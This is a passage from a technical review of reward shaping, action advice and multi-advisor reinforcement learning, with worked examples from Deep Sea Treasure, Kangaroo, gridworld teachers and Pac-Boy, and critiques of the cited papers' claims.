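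For example, suppose a submarine starts with a table of zeros and a learning rate of 0.1, and tries two first moves, down and right, once each. Moving down finds the treasure worth 1, and the entry for that move becomes 0.1 × −0.70 = −0.07. Moving right finds nothing yet, and its entry becomes 0.1 × −0.85 = −0.085. If training stopped here, the submarine would go down. With a potential of 1 in the cell to the right, the entry for moving right would be 0.1 × (−0.85 + 1) = 0.015, and the submarine would go right, as the best policy does. With a potential of −1, that entry would be −0.185, and the submarine would need more experience to learn that right is better.

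The effect also appeared in the experiments. In the original Deep Sea Treasure, the hypervolume of the well-advised agents rose above 762 during training, then fell back to that value. The agents were temporarily finding treasures in the concave part of the front, which no weighted sum selects in the end. Stopping those runs early would have produced a different set of policies.

### Making any advice safe

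People don't naturally give advice as scores for states. They are more likely to say "turn right here" or to reward a move they like. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

Letting the potential depend on the action allows more specific advice, but the potential no longer shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state equally. Once learning is complete, each Q-value is too low by Φ(s, a), so the actions the adviser recommends look worse. Suppose an adviser assigns a potential of 10 to moving right on the first move and 0 to moving down. The true values are 6.15 and −0.70, but the agent learns −3.85 and −0.70. If it picks the action with the higher learned value, it goes down, even though moving right is more valuable and is what the adviser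 recommended. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to each Q-value whenever it chooses an action.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to remove the need for a hand-written potential. The adviser rewards whatever it likes. While learning the task, the agent also learns a potential Φ, which is the expected total of the adviser's rewards with their signs reversed. The researchers claimed that if Φ starts at zero, the agent can ignore the correction and still learn the best policy.

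Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that this claim is false. The Q-values are off by the current potential, which changes as the agent learns. The original proof used the initial potential instead, which is zero and is the right correction only for the first step.

Once the agent has learned Φ, the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the adviser's reward on average. The agent then effectively receives the original bonus, without the usual guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

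Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a two-by-two grid, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and a bad adviser gives a bonus of 1 for moves away from it. With their discount factor of 0.3, an agent next to the goal can get a return of 1 by entering it, or 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.10 by moving away and coming back forever. Agents trained with the 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back fixed this.

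However, the corrected method learned more slowly with *good* advice than an agent with no advice. If the adviser's rewards are positive, Φ becomes increasingly negative during training. The correction uses the latest value of Φ, while earlier shaping rewards used values closer to zero. The correction therefore subtracts more than the shaping added, which makes the recommended actions look worse than they should.

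Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent keeps one table for the task and another for the total reward it expects from the adviser. It adds the two tables, multiplying the adviser's by a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0, and chooses the action with the highest sum. This resembles the action biasing described earlier, except that the adviser's table includes rewards expected from later advice and its influence ends at a fixed point. PIES found the best policy despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent, including on a 20-by-20 grid where the adviser rewarded every move right or down.

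One weakness is the schedule for removing advice. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues removed bad advice after five episodes and good advice after 50 because they knew which was which. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the related criticism that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and give good advice too little time.

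Forbes and colleagues keep the bonus throughout training but subtract it from the agent's reward later. They work mainly with *intrinsic motivation*, which rewards an agent for things like visiting unfamiliar places. Their first method subtracts the whole bonus at the end of the episode, adjusted for discounting. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 1 becomes a subtraction of 2.87 ten steps later. A more general version spreads the subtractions over the episode. The bonus must not depend on actions the agent takes afterwards, or the agent could still gain from it. In two small test environments, these methods kept agents from settling on inferior policies and sometimes sped up training.

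Repayment may also remove the benefit of the bonus on harder problems. According to Bahrpeyma, earlier corrections of this type did no better than unshaped exploration in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare. A later method kept the benefit. It uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the bonus only where the bonus would make a worse action look as good as the best one.

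### Bonuses written by language models

Language models can now write shaping rewards, which makes arbitrary advice much easier to produce but raises the same safety problem. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that two well-known systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, use rewards without the potential-based form, so a mistake by the language model can change which policy is best. The paper instead uses the language model's judgement of a state as a potential.

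*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses unrestricted rewards and says that they carry no guarantee. It warns that a bonus given at every step can favour long episodes, as the treasure adviser's did. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change the agent's preferences. For example, giving the submarine 0.5 the first time it reaches a point ten moves from the start would raise the score of the treasure worth 112 to 6.25, just above the 6.15 for the treasure worth 92.

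Two other methods turn a model's judgement into a potential. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) gives higher potentials to states where more of the task appears complete. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) updates its potentials throughout training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials may change over time, provided the agent uses each state's potential as it stood when the agent left the first state and when it arrived in the next.

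That condition is easy to break in practice because many agents store past steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that if a program keeps the old score for the departure but recalculates the one for the arrival, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both avoids this, but the reward then keeps changing, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the agent will learn. Potentials limit how much a language model's mistakes can harm the final policy, but they can't make its advice useful.

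### Rewards learned from people's comparisons

Designers can also learn the reward itself by asking people which of two attempts at a task is better. Many different rewards may fit the answers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that this is harmless if all those rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. For instance, if an agent only needs the best policy, it can use either of two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, though the difference would matter under a threshold rule.

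With several objectives, the ambiguity can be more serious. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), an expert comparing two attempts can say that the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they can't be compared. The last answer is informative because it suggests that each attempt is better on a different objective. In their model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum of the differences between the attempts on all objectives and on how widely those differences are spread.

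For two objectives, this leaves two uncertainties. The first is which learned component represents treasure and which represents time. Suppose a designer gives a weight of 0.15 to the component that seems to be treasure but is really time. Treasure then gets a weight of 0.85, and the submarine travels 19 moves to the farthest treasure.

The second is the size of the conflict between the objectives. If the expert values moves and treasure exactly as the two rewards do, the longer trip to the treasure worth 116 differs from the trip to the treasure worth 92 by −5 on time and +24 on treasure, a sum of 19. A learned reward might halve the gap between these differences, making them +2.25 and +16.75, which have the same sum. If the expert's assumed sensitivity to conflict is also doubled, the predicted answers stay the same. But the longer trip then seems better on both objectives, so the treasure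 worth 92 drops off the learned front.

Drago and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, any policy selected by a weighted sum of the learned rewards would also be selected by some weighted sum of the true rewards. But the learned rewards may miss part of the true front. When the spread is half its true size, weights from 0 to 1 on the learned treasure reward correspond to true weights from 0.25 to 0.75. In the convex problem, weights in this range select only the treasures worth 116, 122 and 124, so the other seven cannot be selected.

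With three or more objectives, the expert's answers can't distinguish a clear improvement from a conflict. For example, differences of (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and the same spread, but the first is a gain on one objective with no loss on the others, while the second is a gain on two objectives and a loss on the third. More comparisons don't help, because an entire learned reward can be rotated in a way that preserves these sums and spreads, which leaves every predicted answer unchanged. The policy that is best with equal weights is always safe to use, but with three objectives, policies for weights far from equal may be only approximately Pareto optimal.

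These results assume that the expert's answers follow the model and that there is enough data to learn their probabilities exactly. A different model of the expert might leave less ambiguity. Some other methods collect feedback on each objective separately, which at least establishes which component is which.

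## A learner choosing among five teachers with different rewards

An adviser who can't change the reward can still tell the learner what to do. Such *action advice* doesn't change what any action is worth to a Q-learner, but it determines which actions the learner finds out about.

Suppose a short route of four moves and a long one of eight lead to the same goal. Reaching the goal earns 10, every other move costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the short route is worth 7.02 and the long one 4.26. An adviser who knows only the long route sends the learner that way every time. The learner's entry for the long route settles at 4.26, while the entry for the short one stays at zero because nobody has tried it. When the adviser leaves, the learner keeps taking the long route until a random move reveals the other. (The traffic signal went back to its own choice when its adviser left, but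 it already had accurate values for both lights.)

### The ladder, and advice that the learner stores

Advice can do more harm if it changes the stored values. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, used an enemy-free version of the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. The agent could learn to play almost perfectly without help. The researchers then added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", and learning got worse. The agent began climbing down the ladder so it could climb up again.

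This happened because they built the rule in by raising the Q-value of going up. Suppose carrying on from the top of the ladder is worth 6, so going up from just below is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If the rule raises that Q-value to 8.4, stepping back down from the top seems to be worth 0.9 × 8.4 = 7.56, which is more than carrying on. If the rule had only replaced the agent's choice while it was on the ladder, stepping down would have been worth 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86, and the agent would have had no reason to do it.

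The example shows how the failure works but not how common it is. Golivand and colleagues also checked whether the trained agent obeyed each of three sensible rules written by GPT-5. It obeyed all three with advance advice alone, and two when they combined that advice with reward shaping.

Their remedy lets the agent ask an expert for advice after each round of training, in the state where its policy is least decided, up to a fixed number of times. The agent follows the advice only with some probability, which can fall over time. The expert can also give a reason, such as "oxygen is low, so go up" in the submarine game Seaquest, and the agent applies the advice wherever the reason holds. In Kangaroo with a hostile monkey, the agent obeyed one of four rules without advice, three with advice on request, and all four when the expert gave reasons. It asked at most three questions. The method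 still raises the stored value of the advised action, so a badly chosen rule could presumably cause the same loop.

Reusing advice in similar states saves the adviser's time, but it also spreads mistakes. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, note that most methods use a piece of advice once and discard it. Storing advice to reuse in exactly the same state hardly helps a robot with continuous sensor readings. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent never met the same state twice, so it never reused any advice. An older method sorts states into a few clusters and reuses advice within each, but for this robot it used only two, so very different situations shared the same advice.

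Liang and Cruz instead train a neural network to summarise the last 16 states, and the agent looks up advice from situations with similar summaries. This sped up early learning in all four of their tasks, though part of the gain may come from the network's training, which used the teacher's actions. In one balancing task, the agent later did worse because it kept averaging old advice that no longer suited it. The method was also still sensitive to errors when the adviser was right only 90% of the time, because it checks whether situations are similar but not whether the advice was good. Zu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CCKS*, similarly argue that current methods for groups of agents that advise one another follow the teacher too closely, without checking whether teacher and student are compatible.

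### Five teachers who know different goals

A learner with several teachers also needs a way to choose between them. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025) reports two experiments on this choice, using a 10-by-10 grid.

In the first setup, reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, and every other step gave −0.1. The goal moved every ten episodes, cycling through the four corners and the centre. Each of the five teachers was a Q-learning agent that had trained on one of these positions for 1,000 episodes. A rule always matched the learner with the teacher trained on the current goal position, so the learner never had to work out which teacher to follow.

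Mesto and Cruz varied the chance of getting advice from the teachers at each step (availability) and the chance that the advice was right (accuracy). Wrong advice was always the worst move in the teacher's table. They tested five levels of each, from 0.2 to 1, and ran each combination 50 times.

| Availability | Accuracy | Average reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teachers | – | −15.83 | 18.1% |
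| 0.2 | 0.2 | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 9.23 | 85.0% |

(The last row contains an inconsistency. With 85% success and 10 for reaching the goal, the average reward could be at most 8.5.)

The paper reports a sharp threshold at 0.6 for both settings, below which the learner did about as badly as it did alone. The experiments included no values between 0.4 and 0.6, so the change could occur anywhere in that range.

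The accuracy threshold probably exists in large part because wrong advice always recommends the worst move. Away from the walls, the best move brings the learner one cell closer to the goal, and the worst takes it one cell farther away. With accuracy ω, a learner that always receives advice therefore gets ω − (1 − ω) = 2ω − 1 cells closer per step on average. This is 0.2 cells at 60% accuracy, zero at 50% and −0.2 at 40%. If wrong advice were a random move instead, it would not change the learner's distance from the goal on average, and a learner with 40% accurate advice would still get 0.4 cells closer per step. The 60% figure is therefore not a reliable guide for advisers that make ordinary mistakes.

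Mesto and Cruz suggest that frequent bad advice misdirects the Q-value updates. But when a learner follows bad advice, Q-learning correctly records a bad result for a bad move. A simpler explanation is that the score includes the bad moves. At full availability the learner makes only the teacher's moves, so the top score mostly measures the teachers' performance. The paper describes no test of the learner's performance after the teachers left.

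Choosing the right teacher matters a great deal when the goal moves. In *The Consensus Paradox*, Mesto and Cruz (2026) let four teachers vote in a similar changing grid, with votes weighted by confidence. The learner succeeded 32.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% when it picked a teacher at random, probably because a teacher's confidence comes from practising its own goal and stays just as high after the goal moves. Mesto and Cruz conclude that disagreement among teachers is a useful sign of change, although they found only a weak correlation (0.277) between disagreement and performance.

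### Five teachers who share a goal

In the second experiment, the goal stayed in one corner and all five teachers had learned to reach it, but with different rewards. The learner always followed the teacher with the highest running total of reward.

The learner followed the "conservative" teacher, which had the lowest goal reward, 93.16% of the time. It followed the teacher with the highest goal reward 1.49% of the time, and the other three together 5.35%. The preference appeared within 100 episodes and held in 24 of the 25 combinations of availability and accuracy. Mesto and Cruz describe this as an emergent aversion to risk, in which learners value consistency over large rewards, and suggest that it could make robots safer.

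They attribute the result to early training, when the learner often fails and step penalties therefore make up most of the running totals. Teachers with small penalties stay ahead, so the learner uses them more and their lead grows. To let readers check this explanation, the table gives each teacher's total reward for 100 steps that never reach the goal and for an 18-move trip from the opposite corner, leaving out any penalty for running out of time.

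| Teacher | Goal | Each step | 100 failed steps | 18-move trip | Expected early share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | −0.1 | −10 | 98.3 | 7% |
| Low penalty | 10 | −0.01 | −1 | 9.83 | 71% |
| Balanced | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | 8.3 | 7% |
| High penalty | 10 | −1 | −100 | −7 | 1% |
| Conservative | 5 | −0.05 | −5 | 4.15 | 14% |

The learner rarely chose the low-penalty teacher, even though its smaller penalty and larger goal reward should make it a better choice than the conservative teacher whether the learner fails or succeeds.

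The last column shows how often the selection rule would choose each teacher before anyone reaches the goal. Every teacher's total is falling, and the learner follows the one whose total has fallen least, which keeps the totals roughly equal. A teacher with a tenth of another's penalty is therefore chosen ten times as often. If penalty size alone determined the early choices, the low-penalty teacher would get about 71% of them and the conservative one about 14%.

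### Lock-in, and whether this is risk aversion

The second half of the explanation, the growing lead, is more convincing. Under the rule, the learner never tries a teacher that is behind. Once the learner reaches the goal with one teacher, that teacher's total rises above zero while the others stay below it. If that teacher is the low-penalty one, the learner would have to take 1,000 steps without reaching the goal to lose the 10 it gained. Each further success extends the lead, so the learner never tests whether another teacher would have done better.

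Lock-in explains why a preference lasts, but something else must have given the conservative teacher the early advantage that made it the favourite nearly every time. The teachers had also trained from different starting positions and with different amounts of random exploration. If the paper lists these settings in the same order as the teachers, the conservative one explored most, with 30% random moves against 10% for the high-reward one, and may have learned good moves for more of the grid. The paper also allows each teacher its own penalty for running out of time but doesn't list the values, and an unusually mild penalty could have protected the conservative teacher's total. If the running totals used the learner's own reward instead of the teachers', the teachers' rewards would affect selection only through the quality of their advice.

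This evidence doesn't justify the term "risk aversion". A risk-averse agent gives up some average reward to make its results less variable, but this selection rule adds up rewards without considering how much they vary. The learner also had no cautious route to prefer, because the best policy under all five reward functions is to take a shortest path to the same corner, and the grid has no hazards to avoid on the way.

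The conservative teacher's goal reward and step penalty are exactly half the balanced teacher's, so apart from any time-out penalty, their rewards express the same preferences in different units. A learner's preference for one teacher over the other therefore can't express an attitude to the task. This is the same problem of units as in the submarine example, but here it affects the choice of teacher.

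The selection rule would keep a learner with a poor teacher who had an early lucky success just as readily as with a good one. It therefore doesn't support Mesto and Cruz's suggestion that people who train robots needn't worry about offering large rewards because the learner will naturally come to prefer steady guidance. A better test would judge every teacher by the learner's own reward, use averages instead of totals, and make the learner try each teacher from time to time. It would also shuffle the starting positions and exploration rates among the reward functions to separate their effects.

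### A value for each adviser in each state

A single running total also hides that an adviser may be good in some states and bad in others. *Two-level Q-learning* keeps one table with a value for each adviser in each state and an ordinary Q-table for actions. In *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues improved an older version of this method and extended it to games with several players.

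In the older version, an adviser's value is the Q-value of the action it has just suggested, which assumes that the learner will follow its own policy afterwards. Subramanian and colleagues instead estimate the return from following the same adviser from then on. Leaving out the other players' actions, the update for adviser k is

H(s, k) ← H(s, k) + α [r + γH(s′, k) − H(s, k)].

They compare the two versions in a small example. A learner has to move right twice to earn 1, and moving down in either cell ends the episode with −1. Adviser A always suggests moving right, and adviser B suggests right or down with equal probability. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, five updates in which B gives one bad suggestion, in the second cell, produce these values:

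| | A, first cell | B, first cell | A, second cell | B, second cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 0.0171 | 0.0171 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| New version | 0.0171 | 0.0072 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

In the first cell, the older version still gives both advisers the same value, because both have suggested moving right there. The new version already gives A a higher value, because B's mistake in the second cell also lowers B's value in the first.

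The new definition has a drawback when advisers are specialists. If an adviser C is always right in the first cell and always wrong in the second, following C throughout is worth 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 from the first cell, compared with −0.5 for the half-random B. The learner would therefore rank C below B in the first cell, even though C's advice there is perfect and the learner could switch to A one step later.

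The learner scores each suggested action by taking the highest value among the advisers who suggest it, then adding the sum of the other agreeing advisers' values divided by the number of visits to the state. Agreement therefore matters less as the learner revisits a state. The rule is meant to favour the majority early on, but when values are negative, agreement lowers an action's score. On a first visit, for example, two agreeing advisers valued at −1 each give their action a score of −2, so it loses to an action suggested by a single adviser valued at −1.5.

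The probability of consulting any adviser falls steadily to zero during training, after which the learner uses only its own Q-table. Bad advice can delay learning, but the learner can still recover. Subramanian and colleagues prove that the Q-values converge if the game meets strict assumptions and the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

The researchers tested the method mainly on Pommerman, a board game in which players lay bombs. The learner trained for 50,000 games with four advisers, then played 1,000 more without them, and the researchers repeated each experiment 30 times. In the first experiment, the best adviser knew every skill needed to win, and the worst suggested random moves. The new method won more games than any of the five existing methods. It also did better than the best adviser, though that difference could be due to chance. Changing the way advisers are valued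 helped more than either of the other two improvements.

The learner came to discount bad advice. In all three Pommerman experiments that tracked this, it consulted the best adviser more often and the random one less often than the older version did. Despite the drawback described above, it also did better than the advisers' average when each adviser knew a different skill and gave more or less random advice outside it. However, none of these advisers was consistently wrong or trying to mislead, and in a harder four-player game the learner didn't match its best adviser.

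### Combining uncertain opinions

Another approach asks how sure each adviser is. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used a frozen lake, a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. Advisers rate cells from −2 to +2. The method turns each rating into an *opinion* with three parts that add up to 1, namely belief b that moving there is good, disbelief d, and uncertainty u. Uncertainty grows with the distance between the adviser and the cell. To combine two opinions, it uses

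b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁ + b₁b₂) / (1 − b₁d₂ − b₂d₁) and u = u₁u₂ / (1 − b₁d₂ − b₂d₁),

and disbelief is whatever remains.

Suppose a nearby adviser rates a cell +2 with an uncertainty of 0.2, which gives a belief of 0.8. A distant adviser rates it −2 with an uncertainty of 0.8, which gives a disbelief of 0.2. The combined opinion has a belief of 0.76, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.19, which is close to the nearby adviser's opinion. The method then combines this opinion with the agent's starting policy, which gives each of the four directions a probability of 25%. This raises the probability of moving into the cell to 43%, and training continues from the adjusted policy.

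Sound advice helped a great deal. On a 12-by-12 lake, an agent without advice reached the goal about 607 times in 10,000 episodes. With one person's advice on 10% of the cells, it succeeded 8,908 times when the advice had no uncertainty and 1,908 times when the uncertainty was 0.8. With two people each advising on 10% of the cells, it succeeded 7,552 times when one stood at the start and the other at the goal, but only 4,925 times when they stood in the other two corners.

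But the agent doesn't learn which advisers to trust. The uncertainty depends only on distance, and the method uses the advice only once, before training begins. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* points out that an adviser might be good at recognising holes but not goals, which distance on the map wouldn't capture. Dagenais and David mention earlier work by Guo and colleagues in which the agent does update its trust in each trainer.

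The experiments used well-meant advice, so they don't show what happens when an adviser is confident and wrong. The formulas suggest the harm could be serious. If the nearby adviser in the example is the mistaken one, and the two ratings are swapped, the probability of moving into the good cell falls from 25% to 9%. If that adviser claims complete certainty, the probability falls to zero, and an agent that picks its moves from these probabilities would never try the move and discover the mistake.

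## One adviser for each fruit in a maze game

Adding up the two traffic observers' figures gave the right answer because both observers assumed the same policy from the next step on. If advisers make different assumptions about the future, the sum can be badly wrong, even when every adviser is competent and they all serve the same overall goal. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues studied this problem in a small maze game called Pac-Boy in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

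The player's character, also called Pac-Boy, moves north, south, east or west through a maze with 76 positions. It always starts in the same place, and each of the other 75 positions has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives a reward of -10. Walking into a wall leaves Pac-Boy where it is, without a penalty. The game ends when the last fruit is gone or after 300 moves.

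A single Q-table for this game would have to cover about 10²⁸ combinations of fruits and positions. The method instead uses one adviser for each possible fruit position. Each fruit adviser uses only Pac-Boy's position and gets a reward only for its own fruit, so it needs just 76 states. Each ghost also has an adviser, which uses the positions of Pac-Boy and that ghost and needs 76² = 5,776 states. Advisers for positions without fruit are inactive, so a typical game starts with about 40 active advisers.

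The learner with five teachers followed one at a time, but here an aggregator uses all the active advisers at once. Each adviser supplies a Q-value for every move, and the aggregator picks the move with the highest sum. Adding makes sense because the game's score is itself the sum of the advisers' rewards. (Advisers for parties with different goals have no such common score.)

Q-decomposition was a forerunner of this design. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from subagents with separate rewards and a central arbitrator that adds up their Q-values. The whole agent learns the best policy if every subagent uses SARSA, but not if every subagent uses Q-learning, because Q-learning's updates don't account for what the arbitrator will actually choose next. According to Laroche and colleagues, this analysis doesn't cover advisers that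 see only part of the state, as those in Pac-Boy do.

### Three assumptions about later moves

A Q-value includes rewards from later moves, so each adviser needs an assumption about who will choose those moves. Laroche and colleagues compare three such assumptions. In the equations below, r_j is adviser j's reward, x_j is the part of the state that the adviser sees, and a prime marks the next step. The right-hand sides are averages over chance events.

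*Egocentric* planning assumes that every later move will be the best one for the adviser's own subgoal:

Q_j(x_j, a) = r_j + γ max Q_j(x′_j, a′)

*Agnostic* planning assumes that later moves will be random. With |A| possible actions, the equation is

Q_j(x_j, a) = r_j + (γ/|A|) Σ Q_j(x′_j, a′), summing over the next actions a′.

*Empathic* planning, which Laroche and colleagues introduced in this form, assumes that the aggregator will choose. If f(x′) is the aggregator's choice in the next state, the equation is

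Q_j(x_j, a) = r_j + γ Q_j(x′_j, f(x′)).

### Why the agent can wait for ever

Suppose an agent can go to either of two goals, each worth 1, or wait. Reaching a goal ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under egocentric planning, each adviser values waiting at 0.9, because it assumes that the agent will go to its own goal on the next move. Waiting therefore has a total value of 1.8. Going to a goal has a total value of only 1, since the other adviser values that move at 0. The agent waits, and because its situation hasn't changed, it keeps waiting and never receives a reward.

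| Planning | Wait | Go to either goal |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 1.8 | 1 |
| Agnostic | 0.86 | 1 |
| Empathic | 0.9 | 1 |

With agnostic planning, each adviser's value for waiting, q, satisfies q = 0.3 × (q + 1 + 0), so q is about 0.43. With empathic planning, the aggregator will go to one goal on the next move, so only one adviser values waiting at 0.9. In both cases the agent goes to a goal at once.

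Laroche and colleagues call a state where egocentric planning favours waiting an *attractor*. They compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. For the agent, however, waiting has a strictly higher score than either goal, so breaking ties at random wouldn't help. This can happen even when the goals have different values. With a discount factor of 0.9 and goals worth 1 and 3, waiting scores 3.6 and the better goal scores 3. At that discount factor, the agent stops waiting only when one goal is worth more than nine times as much as the other.

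The same thing happens in the maze. Suppose Pac-Boy has a wall to the south and a fruit two moves away in each of the other directions. Going north leaves one fruit one move away and the other two three moves away, for a score of 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.358. Walking into the wall leaves all three fruits two moves away and scores 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, so Pac-Boy keeps walking into the wall.

Both scores are too high. Pac-Boy needs at least four moves to get from one of these fruits to another, so at best it can eat them on the second, sixth and tenth moves, which is worth 0.9 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁹ = 1.88. The egocentric score counts the three journeys as if Pac-Boy could make them all at once.

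The mistake is an exchange of a maximum and a sum. The correct value of a move for the whole task is

r + γ max Σ Q_j(x′, a′),

where the agent chooses one next action for all the advisers together. Adding up the egocentric equations gives

r + γ Σ max Q_j(x′_j, a′),

where each adviser chooses separately. The second expression is never smaller than the first, and they are equal only if some action is best for every adviser. In the two-goal example, the sum of the maxima is 1 + 1 = 2, while the maximum of the sums is 1. Waiting looks attractive because it keeps the advisers in disagreement, which is where the overestimate is large.

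An agent can be trapped even if it cannot stand still. In an earlier version of the paper, Pac-Boy stands in a two-by-two square with eight fruits around it, two on each side. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating an adjacent fruit from one corner scores 6.21, while moving to another corner scores 6.50. The scores are the same at the new corner, so Pac-Boy keeps moving between corners without eating anything.

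### Conditions that rule attractors out

Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if every adviser is *progressive*, meaning that no action is worse for its subgoal than waiting one turn. In symbols, every Q_j(x_j, a) is at least γ times that adviser's highest Q-value in the same state. Adding these inequalities shows that every action scores at least as much as waiting. Some scheduling problems satisfy this condition, because working on one job only delays the others. Mazes don't satisfy it, because a step towards one fruit can be a step away from another. Tasks that can end with some goals unfinished, such as the two-goal example, don't satisfy it either.

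A low discount factor γ, of at most 1/(|A| − 1), also rules out attractors, provided that no reward is negative and the agent can undo any action with another. For Pac-Boy's four moves, this limit is 1/3. For example, with a fruit on each side of Pac-Boy, eating one scores 1 + 3γ² and waiting would score 4γ. At a discount factor of 0.4, these scores are 1.48 and 1.6, so the position is an attractor. Pac-Boy still eats a fruit, however, because waiting requires a wall to walk into and there is none here.

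For this reason, Laroche and colleagues relax the limit in practice to 1/(|A| − 2), or 1/2. Their low setting of 0.4 lies between the two limits, so it allows attractors but shouldn't leave Pac-Boy stuck in one. The theorem covers only the fruits, since the ghosts bring negative rewards.

Ruling out attractors ensures only that an agent using egocentric planning keeps making progress on some goal while it can. The agent may still pursue its goals in a poor order, so the planning isn't necessarily optimal.

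### Why empathic planning can be optimal

If every adviser sees the full state, empathic planning leads to the best policy for the whole task. The proof adds up the advisers' equations. Writing Q for the sum of the Q_j,

Q(x, a) = r + γ Σ Q_j(x′, f(x′)) = r + γ Q(x′, f(x′)) = r + γ max Q(x′, a′).

The first step holds because the advisers' rewards add up to r, the second because every adviser assumes the same next action, and the third because the aggregator always picks the action with the highest sum. The result is the standard equation for the optimal Q-values of the whole task. That equation has only one solution, so Q must equal those optimal values.

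This argument identifies the correct values but doesn't by itself show that learning reaches them. Laroche and colleagues also show that, when every adviser sees the full state, updating each one towards the aggregator's next choice is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning on the total reward, which converges under standard conditions.

The separate values could be wrong even if their sum was right. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proved in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* that each separate value also converges when the agent stores its values in a table. This was difficult to prove because the updates depend on the aggregator's choices, which change during learning. The proof shows that after finitely many updates, further updates pull every separate value towards the correct one.

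Pac-Boy's advisers don't meet the full-state condition. A fruit adviser receives only Pac-Boy's position, which doesn't show whether the aggregator is about to go for another fruit or avoid a ghost. The adviser's values have to be based on what the aggregator usually does from that position. As a result, the values aren't guaranteed to converge, although Laroche and colleagues never saw them fail to.

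### What happened in Pac-Boy

The researchers trained each system for 50 rounds of 20,000 moves and played 80 test games after each round. Eating every fruit without touching a ghost would score 37.5 on average, while random play scores about −80.

Egocentric planning with a discount factor of 0.4 came close to the maximum score. At 0.9, it did barely better than the weakest baseline, linear Q-learning with the same inputs as the advisers. Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came near, then dodged it perfectly. Empathic planning at 0.9 was also nearly optimal after about ten rounds, although it sometimes struggled to finish the last fruits and took about 20 more moves per game than egocentric planning at 0.4. A standard deep-learning agent levelled off at a score of about 20.

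Agnostic planning did better than that agent but rarely ate all the fruits, because its ghost advisers overestimated the danger. Suppose one of the four moves from a certain cell would hit a ghost. An egocentric ghost adviser assumes that Pac-Boy will choose a safe move, so that move adds no penalty. An agnostic one assumes a 25% chance of losing 10, which lowers the value of entering the cell by 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, more than two fruits are worth. When few fruits remain, such penalties can outweigh all of them. (One passage of the paper attributes this problem to empathic planning, but the paper's graph and conclusion show that it means agnostic planning.)

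Different advisers can make different assumptions. Laroche and colleagues also combined egocentric ghost advisers with empathic fruit advisers, which worked very well even with a high discount factor. Ghost advisers only push Pac-Boy away from places, so they can't trap it between goals.

A low discount factor may help with this problem, but it also shrinks distant rewards almost to zero. A fruit ten moves away is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.39 with a discount factor of 0.9 and only 0.4⁹ = 0.0003 with one of 0.4. The researchers tested the effect of this by adding random noise to every adviser's reward on every move. Empathic planning with a discount factor of 0.9 did better under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 than egocentric planning with a discount factor of 0.4 did under noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Laroche and colleagues take this as support for empathic planning in general, though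 it comes from one small game where going to the nearest fruit is already a good strategy.

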